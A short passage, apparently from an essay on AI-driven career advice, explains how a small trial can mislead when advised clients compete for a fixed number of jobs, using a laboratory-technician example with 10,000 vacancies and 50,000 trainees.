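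A small test can still mislead when clients compete for the same jobs. If an area has 10,000 vacancies for laboratory technicians, advice to become one may look excellent in a trial with 500 people. If 50,000 people then train on the AI's advice, at least 40,000 of them won't get one of those jobs. To avoid this, the AI would have to recommend different jobs to different people and track how many it had sent towards each.
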